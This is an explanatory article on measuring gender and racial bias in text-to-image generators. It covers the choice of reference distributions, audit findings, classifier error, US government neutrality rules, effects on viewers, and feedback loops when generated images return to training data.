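People who dislike a system's default often ask for a neutral one. If a system shows 80% of doctors as men, an auditor can judge whether that is neutral or biased only by comparing it with another share, called the reference distribution. Auditors who choose different references can reach opposite verdicts on the same images.

### Five possible references

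An equal split is the easiest standard to justify. "A photo of a doctor" gives no reason to prefer either sex, so a system that favours one adds something the user didn't ask for. An equal split also needs no employment data and doesn't require new pictures to repeat past exclusion from a profession. For race, though, the result depends on how the groups are defined. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses four main groups, so equal shares would make 25% of the people pictured Asian. The FairFace classifier has seven, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, which would raise the Asian share to 43%.

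Real-world shares suit pictures meant to inform, such as those in a careers leaflet, because they don't mislead readers about who does the job today. But someone has to choose the country, the year and the exact occupation. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, use 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which women are 48% of scientists. That category includes both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). For "cleaner", they had to average the figures for janitors (29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (89%). *BAFIS* (2026), an audit with English and German prompts, uses figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency instead.

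Matching the workforce can also repeat its inequalities. Only 5% of American lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether pictures of lawyers should reproduce that share. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, likewise warn that a match with labour statistics doesn't make a model fair and shows only that the model hasn't made the bias worse.

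Comparing a model's outputs with its training data is the right test for an engineer who wants to know what the model itself added. Seshadri and colleagues used this comparison to trace much of the apparent bias amplification to mismatches between training captions and prompts. It can't show whether the data were acceptable, and outsiders can't make it for commercial systems whose data are private.

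There is also a strong case for showing what the user probably has in mind, since the picture is for the user. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it eventually wanted images "more localized to any one user's particular location". Taken literally, however, this standard can remove all variety. Suppose that 78% of people who ask for a surgeon have a man in mind (an invented figure). The best guess for each user is then always a man, which satisfies 78% of them. Showing men 78% of the time would satisfy only 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%.

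A standard of variety requires only that repeated requests show a range of people, without setting exact shares for each group. This suits a designer who wants options to choose from, but it is a weak standard, because one woman among twenty men may be enough to meet it.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, don't pick a winner. Their tool has the user declare a target, such as equal shares, national statistics or a custom mix, and then writes prompts for each group in those proportions. In their example for a doctor, a language model supplies a target of 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, along with a confidence of 0.82. For "a happy person", which has no population statistics, the tool falls back on equal shares of six skin types. It measures the result by

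alignment error = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the target share for group i and pᵢ is the share in the images. Nizam and Davis calculate this only for skin-tone targets, because racial labels don't correspond neatly to skin tones. A declared target can still be a bad one, and the language model can get its statistics wrong, but other people can at least see the target and dispute it.

### The same pilots under two references

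Pilots show how much the choice matters. Gupta and Brown use American figures in which 91% of pilots are men. They made 100 images of pilots with each of four Stable Diffusion models. The table compares three of the results with an even split and with the workforce.

| Model | Men among the pilots | Compared with an even split | Compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model with the fewest men | 80% | 30 points too many men | 11 points too few men |
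| Earlier model with the most men | 88% | 38 points too many men | 3 points too few men |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 98% | 48 points too many men | 7 points too many men |

The model with 80% men is the least biased of the three by the first reference but the most biased by the second, where it favours women. The model with 88% men is badly skewed by the first reference and nearly perfect by the second. With 100 images per model, the gap between 7 and 11 points could be chance, but the change of direction for the 80% model is probably real.

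### Why one picture can't be balanced

All these shares describe many images. A picture of one doctor shows 100% of one sex, which is 50 points from an even split, so a picture of a woman is no more neutral than one of a man. A complaint about a single picture therefore has to rest on something else, such as a historical error or a demeaning pose. A group portrait can show proportions, but an odd number of people, such as three construction workers, can't be split evenly between men and women.

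Small sets have a milder version of the problem. A system with an exactly even split would still differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points in sets of ten images, 9 in sets of 20 and 4 in sets of 100, so an auditor who reports that difference as bias would find bias even in this system.

### Is an untouched model neutral?

Some people argue that providers should leave the model alone, because without preference training or prompt rewriting, nobody has imposed a view of who doctors should be. As a rule about a provider's conduct, this has real merit. It would prevent errors like those in Gemini's historical pictures, and it doesn't require anyone to sort people by race.

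It doesn't single out one model, though, because before any fine-tuning, developers have already decided which languages to collect, which images to filter out, how much weight to give each collection and whether software rewrites the captions. A safety filter alone made OpenAI's GLIDE show almost only men for "a ceo".

Someone must also choose the sampling settings. Without preference training, the invented doctor model produces 70% men at a guidance scale of 1 and 85% at a scale of 2. Neither scale is untouched in any useful sense. A scale of 1 is the natural choice mathematically, but few users would accept its pictures. A provider that does nothing to adjust the gender mix has still chosen one of these outputs, perhaps without checking what the mix is.

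### What audits have found

The best-known audits of occupations date from 2023. According to Mucher and colleagues, Bianchi and colleagues used 10 prompts with 100 images each, and Luccioni and colleagues used 146 prompts with 30 images each. Naik and Nushi report that Bianchi's team found that Stable Diffusion produced racial and gender stereotypes from simple, neutral prompts, and that some of them persisted when the prompts were carefully expanded. Gupta and Brown describe the main finding of Luccioni's team as pervasive male and white dominance.

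Naik and Nushi generated 50 images per prompt with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and had three crowdworkers label each one. For "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's images showed men and 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. Across 43 occupations, the share of women correlated strongly with US labour statistics (0.84 and 0.87), but it came within 5 points of the official figure for only eight occupations in one model and seven in the other. Small samples explain only part of this mismatch. With 50 images, a model that exactly matched an evenly split occupation would land within 5 points about half the time, which is still far more often than eight in 43.

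Newer commercial systems can have even stronger defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) prompted two systems with four near-synonyms in January 2026 and generated 400 images for each combination.

| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
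| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Across the two systems, 38.5% of the people shown were men, a fairly moderate figure that fits neither system. An auditor who tested only the word "someone" would have concluded that GPT Image leaned towards women. Race varied much less, and software labelled about 96% of the people in both systems' images as white.

Gupta and Brown's audit covers older, downloadable models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with 20 occupations and 8,000 images. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. The share rose from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in Stable Diffusion XL, then fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so newer releases weren't consistently more balanced. Between 82% and 99% of scientists were men, depending on the model. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in Midjourney, which showed a man in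 82.1% of images when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when the prompt described the work instead.

Mucher and colleagues audited race in three models, with 100 images for each of 150 prompts. Besides occupations, they used places and surnames, for which the US census also supplies racial shares. They measured the gap by the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σₓ | P(x) − Q(x) |

P(x) is the share of images that show group x, and Q(x) is that group's share in the census. A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the images would have to show a different group to match the census. Flux Schnell averaged a distance of 0.310, Google's Imagen 4 Fast 0.312 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo 0.452.

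The ranking partly reflects the choice of country used for comparison. Stable Diffusion produced many Asian faces, which Mucher and colleagues say would fit the world's population better than America's, and it had the widest range of skin tones. Imagen came much closer to the census on average, but only 172 of its images, about 1%, showed people labelled Black. Its share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%.

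Models also have a default country for settings. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used five open models to generate images of houses, food, clothing and other subjects for six countries, and repeated the prompts without naming a country. It grouped the images by visual similarity and compared how each country's images were spread across the groups. The images from prompts that named no country were closest to those for the United States, with a similarity of 0.892 out of 1.

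### How OpenAI measured its own system

Developers can test their systems before release, with access that outsiders lack. In March 2025, OpenAI published results for DALL-E 3 and its successor, the image generator in GPT-4o. It tested them with open prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", sampling each prompt 20 times.

| Prompts about one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 86% | 79% |
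| Prompts that gave both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Share labelled white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI scales entropy so that equal groups always score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.27, far below the 0.74 it would have scored if every prompt had given 79% men. OpenAI appears to average the score over prompts. If so, most prompts leaned much more heavily towards one gender, and 54% of them gave a single gender in all 20 images. The overall share of men doesn't show this, because prompts that gave only women offset some of those that gave only men.

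The test for whether both genders appear is easy to pass. In a set of 20 images, the invented system with 94% male doctors would show at least one woman 71% of the time. OpenAI had a separate test for prompts with one expected answer, such as "the founding fathers". GPT-4o scored 97% on it and DALL-E 3 scored 92%. For the other prompts, OpenAI wrote that its data didn't imply a single "correct" balance.

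OpenAI's later reports, the *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 and the card for Images 2.5, give detailed rates for images that break the company's rules, but not how often the models depict people of each gender or race. The company may still measure this internally, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the defaults improved after GPT-4o.

### Errors in the measurements

A generated person has no sex or race to look up, so audits record how the person appears to a classifier or a human judge. If an auditor knows the error rates, a simple correction is possible:

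true share of men = (measured share − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here m is the share of men that the classifier labels as women, and f is the share of women that it labels as men. If the classifier labels 94% of the images as men and both error rates are 4%, the corrected share of men is 0.90 / 0.92, or 98%. Errors matter most for the group that rarely appears, and in this example about two-thirds of the images labelled as women actually show men.

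The error rates are often uncertain. Gupta and Brown's classifier agreed with one author on 48 of 50 images, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An error rate in that range can't overturn their finding of a male majority, but it could change the figures for occupations with very few women.

Race is harder to label. Two members of Mucher and colleagues' team had an agreement score of 0.786 out of 1 with each other, and their agreement with the AI classifier averaged 0.715. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was 0.463, and most disagreements were over whether to label someone Hispanic or White. Measuring skin colour directly avoids racial labels, but lighting and makeup can affect the result. Balestrio noticed that blush on women's cheeks could make their skin register as darker.

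Automated scores can even show the opposite trend from human ratings. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, compared the attractiveness of generated and photographed faces. Midjourney's faces scored higher than the photographs, and from version 6 to version 8 that gap shrank in the software's scores but grew in human ratings, from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

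Some samples are too small for the conclusions people might draw from them. The Midjourney audit used one image per occupation for each style of prompt, which is enough to estimate an overall share but not the share for any single job. Seo and colleagues made ten per occupation with each model. Gupta and Brown report that newer models are more sensitive to wording, based on the share of men varying by 13.3 points between prompt templates in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and by 9.6 in version 1.5. But each template had only 20 images, and for an occupation with 80% men, chance alone would produce a variation of about 9 points.

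Commercial systems also change between audits. OpenAI's own test found that 86% of the people in DALL-E 3's pictures of individuals were men, *BAFIS* found an equal split, and Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found more women than men. The studies used different prompts, and Hammad and Sowah suspect that OpenAI's hidden prompt changes caused their result. Researchers can no longer settle the question because OpenAI has retired the model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI wouldn't disclose whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion. Once a provider stops returning revised prompts, as xAI did, an auditor can't separate the effects of prompt rewriting from those of the image model.

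### Changing one part at a time

An auditor measures what one part contributes by changing only that part, as Urman and colleagues did for rewriting and Kim and colleagues did for guidance.

Comparing two releases of a product can't isolate the cause of a difference because, as Alvero and colleagues point out, a new release can change the training data, preference tuning, filters and architecture all at once. Comparing models under identical settings can also be misleading. Gupta and Brown used the same seeds, guidance scale, number of steps and image size for all four models, but the size was 512 by 512 pixels, and Stability AI designed Stable Diffusion XL for 1,024 by 1,024. Running that model at the smaller size could have raised its share of men, which was 81%.

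The combined effect of two changes also isn't always the sum of their separate effects. The table shows the share of men in the invented doctor example at two guidance scales, with and without a rewriter that adds "female" to half of the requests.

| Share of men (invented numbers) | Guidance scale 1 | Guidance scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 80% | 94% |
| With the rewriter | 40% | 47% |

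Raising the guidance scale adds 14 points to the share of men without the rewriter but only 7 with it, because half of the rewritten prompts specify a woman and guidance can't add men to those images. Suppose an auditor starts with the full system, which produces 47% men, and tests each part separately. Switching off the rewriter adds 47 points, and lowering the guidance scale removes 7. Adding these effects together gives 87% men, but the real figure with both changes is 80%.

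The rewriter replaces prompts instead of multiplying the odds by a fixed amount, so converting to odds doesn't help here, and the auditor has to test the combinations. Two parts with two settings each need four tests, and five such parts need 32. For a closed product, usually only the provider can run them.

### Government rules on neutrality

A US executive order of 23 July made neutrality a condition for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), presents diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort the accuracy of AI output. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, gives instructions for applying the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

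Under those principles, models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", as Government Executive (2025) reported. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. They should also apply the guidance to image tools, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), though its requirements don't apply to national security systems. The policy was still in effect in May 2026, when the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) set out how the department would implement it.

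The principles give a clear answer for a historical prompt such as the one about the founders of the invented Harwich Medical Society, because accuracy requires showing eight men. For an open prompt about a scientist, neither principle determines what share of the images should show each group. A vendor could defend the workforce figure as objective, or could leave the model's output unchanged because the vendor had added no ideology. In Gupta and Brown's models, those two answers differ by 30 to 47 percentage points.

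American law may also limit a public body's power to require demographic targets. Mucher and colleagues argue that requiring AI companies to meet such targets could amount to compelled speech. They also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions, which called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". Neither point comes from a case about image generators. They propose that public bodies compare a system's images with census figures before buying the system, without setting a required share. One school district could then look for local proportions and another for a more even mix.

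## What repeated defaults do to viewers and to later models

Arguments over the right reference distribution matter more if images change what people believe. Several research teams have tested whether they do by showing people generated images and measuring their judgements soon afterwards.

### Estimates and choices straight after viewing

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with American participants. In each one, people looked at six generated images, answered a few questions about each image and then estimated a percentage. In one experiment, the images showed people in a single job, such as accountants, and participants estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men. Some participants saw six men, while others saw three men and three women. In the other experiments,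 participants estimated what percentage of people in a job are White, what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards and what percentage of Middle Eastern women cover their heads. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any images.

Compared with those people, participants who saw the more varied images gave less stereotyped estimates in all four experiments. Those who saw uniform images gave more stereotyped estimates in three, but the change wasn't significant in the fourth, which asked about White people. Telling participants that the images came from AI rather than from an artist made no significant difference, but AlDahoul and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a small one.

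Uniform sets like these are common. The hypothetical system that draws 94% of doctors as men would draw all six doctors in a set as men 69% of the time.

Generated pictures can shift a person's estimate even if the person isn't prejudiced. Suppose someone thinks 60% of accountants are men, and holds that view as firmly as if they had met 30 accountants, 18 of them men. If they treat six generated pictures of male accountants as six more accountants they have met, their estimate rises to 24 out of 36, or 67%. Pictures of three men and three women would lower it to 58%. In both cases they are wrong to count the pictures, because the pictures aren't a sample of real accountants.

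A less stereotyped estimate isn't always more accurate. In the experiment on race, only one of the six people in the varied set was White, well below the White share of the American population. Participants had also just recorded the race or gender of everyone in the images, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured choices instead of estimates. They repeatedly showed 100 participants photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, one group saw Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. 85% of those images showed white men.

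Among participants who looked at generated images, the share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at fractals, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. These changes differ by about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A follow-up experiment replicated the effect, but the researchers didn't test how long it lasted.

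People may not notice such an influence. In a separate task with moving dots, Glickman and Sharot found that participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had affected their answers. Asking users whether generated images have changed their views is therefore a weak test.

### An experiment that found no increase in bias

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, looked for a change in a more general stereotype, the association between men and exceptional intelligence. Across three studies, they analysed data from 1,881 people. Most used a simulated image generator with prompts for 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and saw four images for each. The researchers controlled how many of the images showed women.

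Participants then took an implicit association test, sorting words such as "she" and "genius" with two keys. A positive score means that someone sorted faster when words for men and words for brilliance shared a key, which indicates that they link the two. The table gives the average scores.

| Images participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images | Not tested | 0.18 | Not tested |
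| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Four of the stereotypical gender per job | 0.18 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Three of the stereotypical gender, one at random | 0.15 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | Not tested | 0.17 |
| Four of the opposite gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped images didn't increase the bias. Images that reversed the stereotype reduced the bias in the first study. In the second, they led to significantly lower bias scores than no images did, but not significantly lower scores than images of objects did. In the third, the effect disappeared. Averaged over the three studies, bias scores after reversed images and after images of objects differed by about 0.11 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance didn't change significantly in the two studies that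 measured them.

Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief look at stereotyped images adds little to a stereotype people already hold. Their measure may also explain why their results differ from those of the other two teams. AlDahoul and colleagues, like Glickman and Sharot, asked about the same group or job that the images showed, while Sim and colleagues tested an association one step removed from the images. A few pictures could change someone's guess about accountants without changing how quickly they connect men with genius.

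Research on other kinds of images makes a wider effect of generated images more plausible, but it can't show how large that effect is. According to Sim and colleagues, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault and colleagues, 2024) found that exposure to stereotyped Google images of occupations was associated with more explicit and implicit gender bias. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), which studied images from popular culture, reports that inclusive content can reduce bias and that uniform content may reinforce it.

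Researchers don't yet know how years of exposure affect viewers. Sim and colleagues found that heavier users of image generators expressed more sexist views, but this is only a correlation, and heavier users may also differ in other ways.

In the third study, participants also chose a policy for image generators. The largest group, 44%, preferred images that showed the real proportions of women and men in each job, and 32% preferred equal numbers. Only 4% preferred images that went against the stereotype to reduce inequality, and 1.3% preferred images that exaggerated real gaps. Audits often find larger imbalances in generated images than in the workforce, so many current defaults match the policy that 1.3% chose.

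### People who look for themselves

Experiments with strangers' faces don't capture what it is like to be missing from the images. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each saw 50 images for each of two prompts that matched their gender or nationality, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Canada".

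A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in the images of Canadians. A woman from Bangladesh saw no women in the images of "a person from Bangladesh". The prompt for a Bangladeshi woman gave better results, but she saw no sign of her Indigenous community. "We're small but we're there", she said. A man from an Indian city accepted that most of the images showed rural people, because most Indians live in rural areas, but he had hoped for one or two that looked like him.

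Some defaults upset people even when the prompt named their group. One nonbinary participant described the people in the images as "women-lite". When the researchers compared the images numerically, those of nonbinary people were much closer to the model's images of women than to its images of men.

For "a woman from Venezuela", 8 of the 50 images were black squares, which Stable Diffusion substitutes for images its safety filter judges unsafe. The Venezuelan participant was angry that the system had produced sexualised images when the prompt hadn't asked for them.

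Interviews like these can show that someone experiences a particular harm and why it matters to them, but they can't show how common it is. Ghosh and colleagues spoke to one or two people per country, and they say their sample may be too small to generalise from. They also showed participants 50 images and asked whether they saw themselves, which makes an absence easier to notice than it would be in ordinary use.

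The Bangladeshi woman's complaint also shows a limit of proportional representation. If a hypothetical group made up 1% of a population, a perfectly proportional system would leave it out of 61% of sets of 50 images. Members of the group could look through several sets without finding anyone like themselves, yet the system would pass any audit based on population shares.

A larger part of the study tested whether the model's typical person matches what users expect. The researchers showed 133 crowdworkers 50 images for "a front-facing photo of a person". Each worker chose 20 and ranked those by how well they fit the worker's expectations. Four of the five images most similar to the rest of the set were picked only 31 to 39 times, compared with about 53 expected by chance. The image that workers most often placed in the top two rows ranked 40th of 50 in similarity to the others. The model's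 most typical output was far from what most workers expected, although their expectations varied a lot.

### Redrawing the same picture a hundred times

Defaults can also build up when models pass outputs to each other without a person in between. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. Stable Diffusion XL made an image from a prompt, LLaVA described it, and the description became the next prompt. They ran this loop 700 times from varied prompts, with 100 rounds per run and seven temperature settings.

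Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* covers runs in which an image model drew a picture, another model described it, and the description became the next prompt. Every run ended in a generic scene. The researchers identified 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, and called the result "visual elevator music". The same thing happened at higher temperatures, with longer starting prompts, and with four image models and four describing models. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images settled after about 100, but some later switched suddenly to another generic motif.

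Hintze attributes this largely to the training data, which reflect what people like to photograph. The drift could happen through the way systems fill in missing details. If each description had a 90% chance (an invented rate) of keeping an unusual detail, such as a bird in place of a hat, the detail would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 rounds. Once it is gone, the image model puts a default in its place, and the next description includes that default as if someone had asked for it. A description can leave out a default too, but the image model will probably put it back. Adding randomness may change when a detail disappears without changing what usually replaces it.

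The experiment by Hintze and colleagues shows how strongly fixed models return to their defaults when nobody intervenes. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presents it as a clue to what might happen when AI trains on its own output, but the researchers didn't retrain either model. They also studied whole scenes, so their results don't show whether a loop that started with a female doctor would end with a male one.

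### How generated images return to training data

Generated images usually reach a later model's training data after someone posts them online and they pass the next developer's filters. They may pass more easily than ordinary photographs if a filter uses an aesthetic score. Some developers also add generated images deliberately, as Zeng and colleagues did for *i1*.

In 2024, Glickman and Sharot cited an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images were circulating online. At the rate OpenAI reported in November 2026, its products alone generate that many in less than four weeks, though people don't post all of them.

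Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults and found that people were more likely to choose a stereotyped image when more of the options were stereotyped. Chance explains some of this, since someone picking at random from three stereotyped images and one other would pick a stereotyped one 75% of the time. Telling people about the stereotypes could lead them to avoid those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless.

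Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, describe the resulting training data as a mixture:

new data = (1 − α) × real images + α × generated images

Whether bias grows depends on α, the generated share of the training data, and on how the next system changes the proportions in that data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that men are 60% of the doctors in real photographs, and that each system draws male doctors at 10 times the odds in its training data. The first system, trained only on real photographs, then draws about 94% of doctors as men. The table shows the results for later systems, which train on a mixture of real photographs and the previous system's images.

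| Generated share of training images (invented numbers) | Men, first system | Men, second system | Men, third system | Men, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 93.8% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| 100% | 93.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% |

As long as some real photographs remain, the share of men settles below 100%. At a generated share of 50%, the rise from 93.8% to 97.4% cuts the share of women by more than half. If each system copied its data faithfully, the odds factor would be 1 and the share of men would stay at 60% in every row. The loop therefore increases the imbalance only if something amplifies it, such as strong guidance or preference training. A system that corrected the imbalance would pass the correction on in the same way.

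### Experiments on training with generated images

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind D²-Align) took about 2.8 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions and generated a new image from each caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the original images with the generated ones, then trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on each resulting dataset.

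The results were mixed. As the share of generated images rose, the gap between men and women narrowed in a test of how well the model found the right image for a caption. The gap between age groups widened, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Half of the results showed no clear trend.

A second test used two image-captioning models trained on versions of the smaller COCO dataset. The researchers measured how much more easily a classifier could guess the skin tone of the person in an image from the models' captions than from the original human ones. For one model, this measure rose from 1.1 when all the training images were real to 3.1 when all were generated. For the other, it was 2.2 in both cases. Gender bias showed no clear trend in either model.

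Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. The original datasets were already skewed, so replacing their images with similarly skewed ones might change little. About 69% of the people labelled by gender in COCO's validation images were men. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also often blurred faces in groups, which may have kept the models from learning some associations with gender or age.

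Other studies also suggest that the outcome depends on the conditions. Taori and colleagues found that adding generated data to later rounds of training could worsen a dataset's biases. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) followed image classifiers over several generations and found that changes in bias depended on factors including the dataset, the classifier's design and the generator's quality.

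Glickman and Sharot's work shows that a network is likely to amplify a small bias in its training answers when those answers are unreliable. People judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers classified 65% of sets as sad. Another test used random answers, 53% of them "sad", and the network classified every set as sad, because the more common answer is always the best guess when the faces don't help predict the answer. When the answers were accurate but had the same small lean towards "sad", the network didn't exaggerate it.

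A classifier has to pick one answer, so it can turn a slight majority into a unanimous one. An image generator draws at random and could in principle keep the original mix. Strong guidance and preference training make it behave more like a classifier, which is a reason to expect bias to grow when image generators are trained on generated images. But Chen and colleagues trained models that match or describe images, so their experiments don't test this prediction directly. They also used much less data than commercial developers do and replaced the images only once. The faces in the generated images were blurred, whereas later generators that draw faces clearly would give the next model clearer examples of their defaults.
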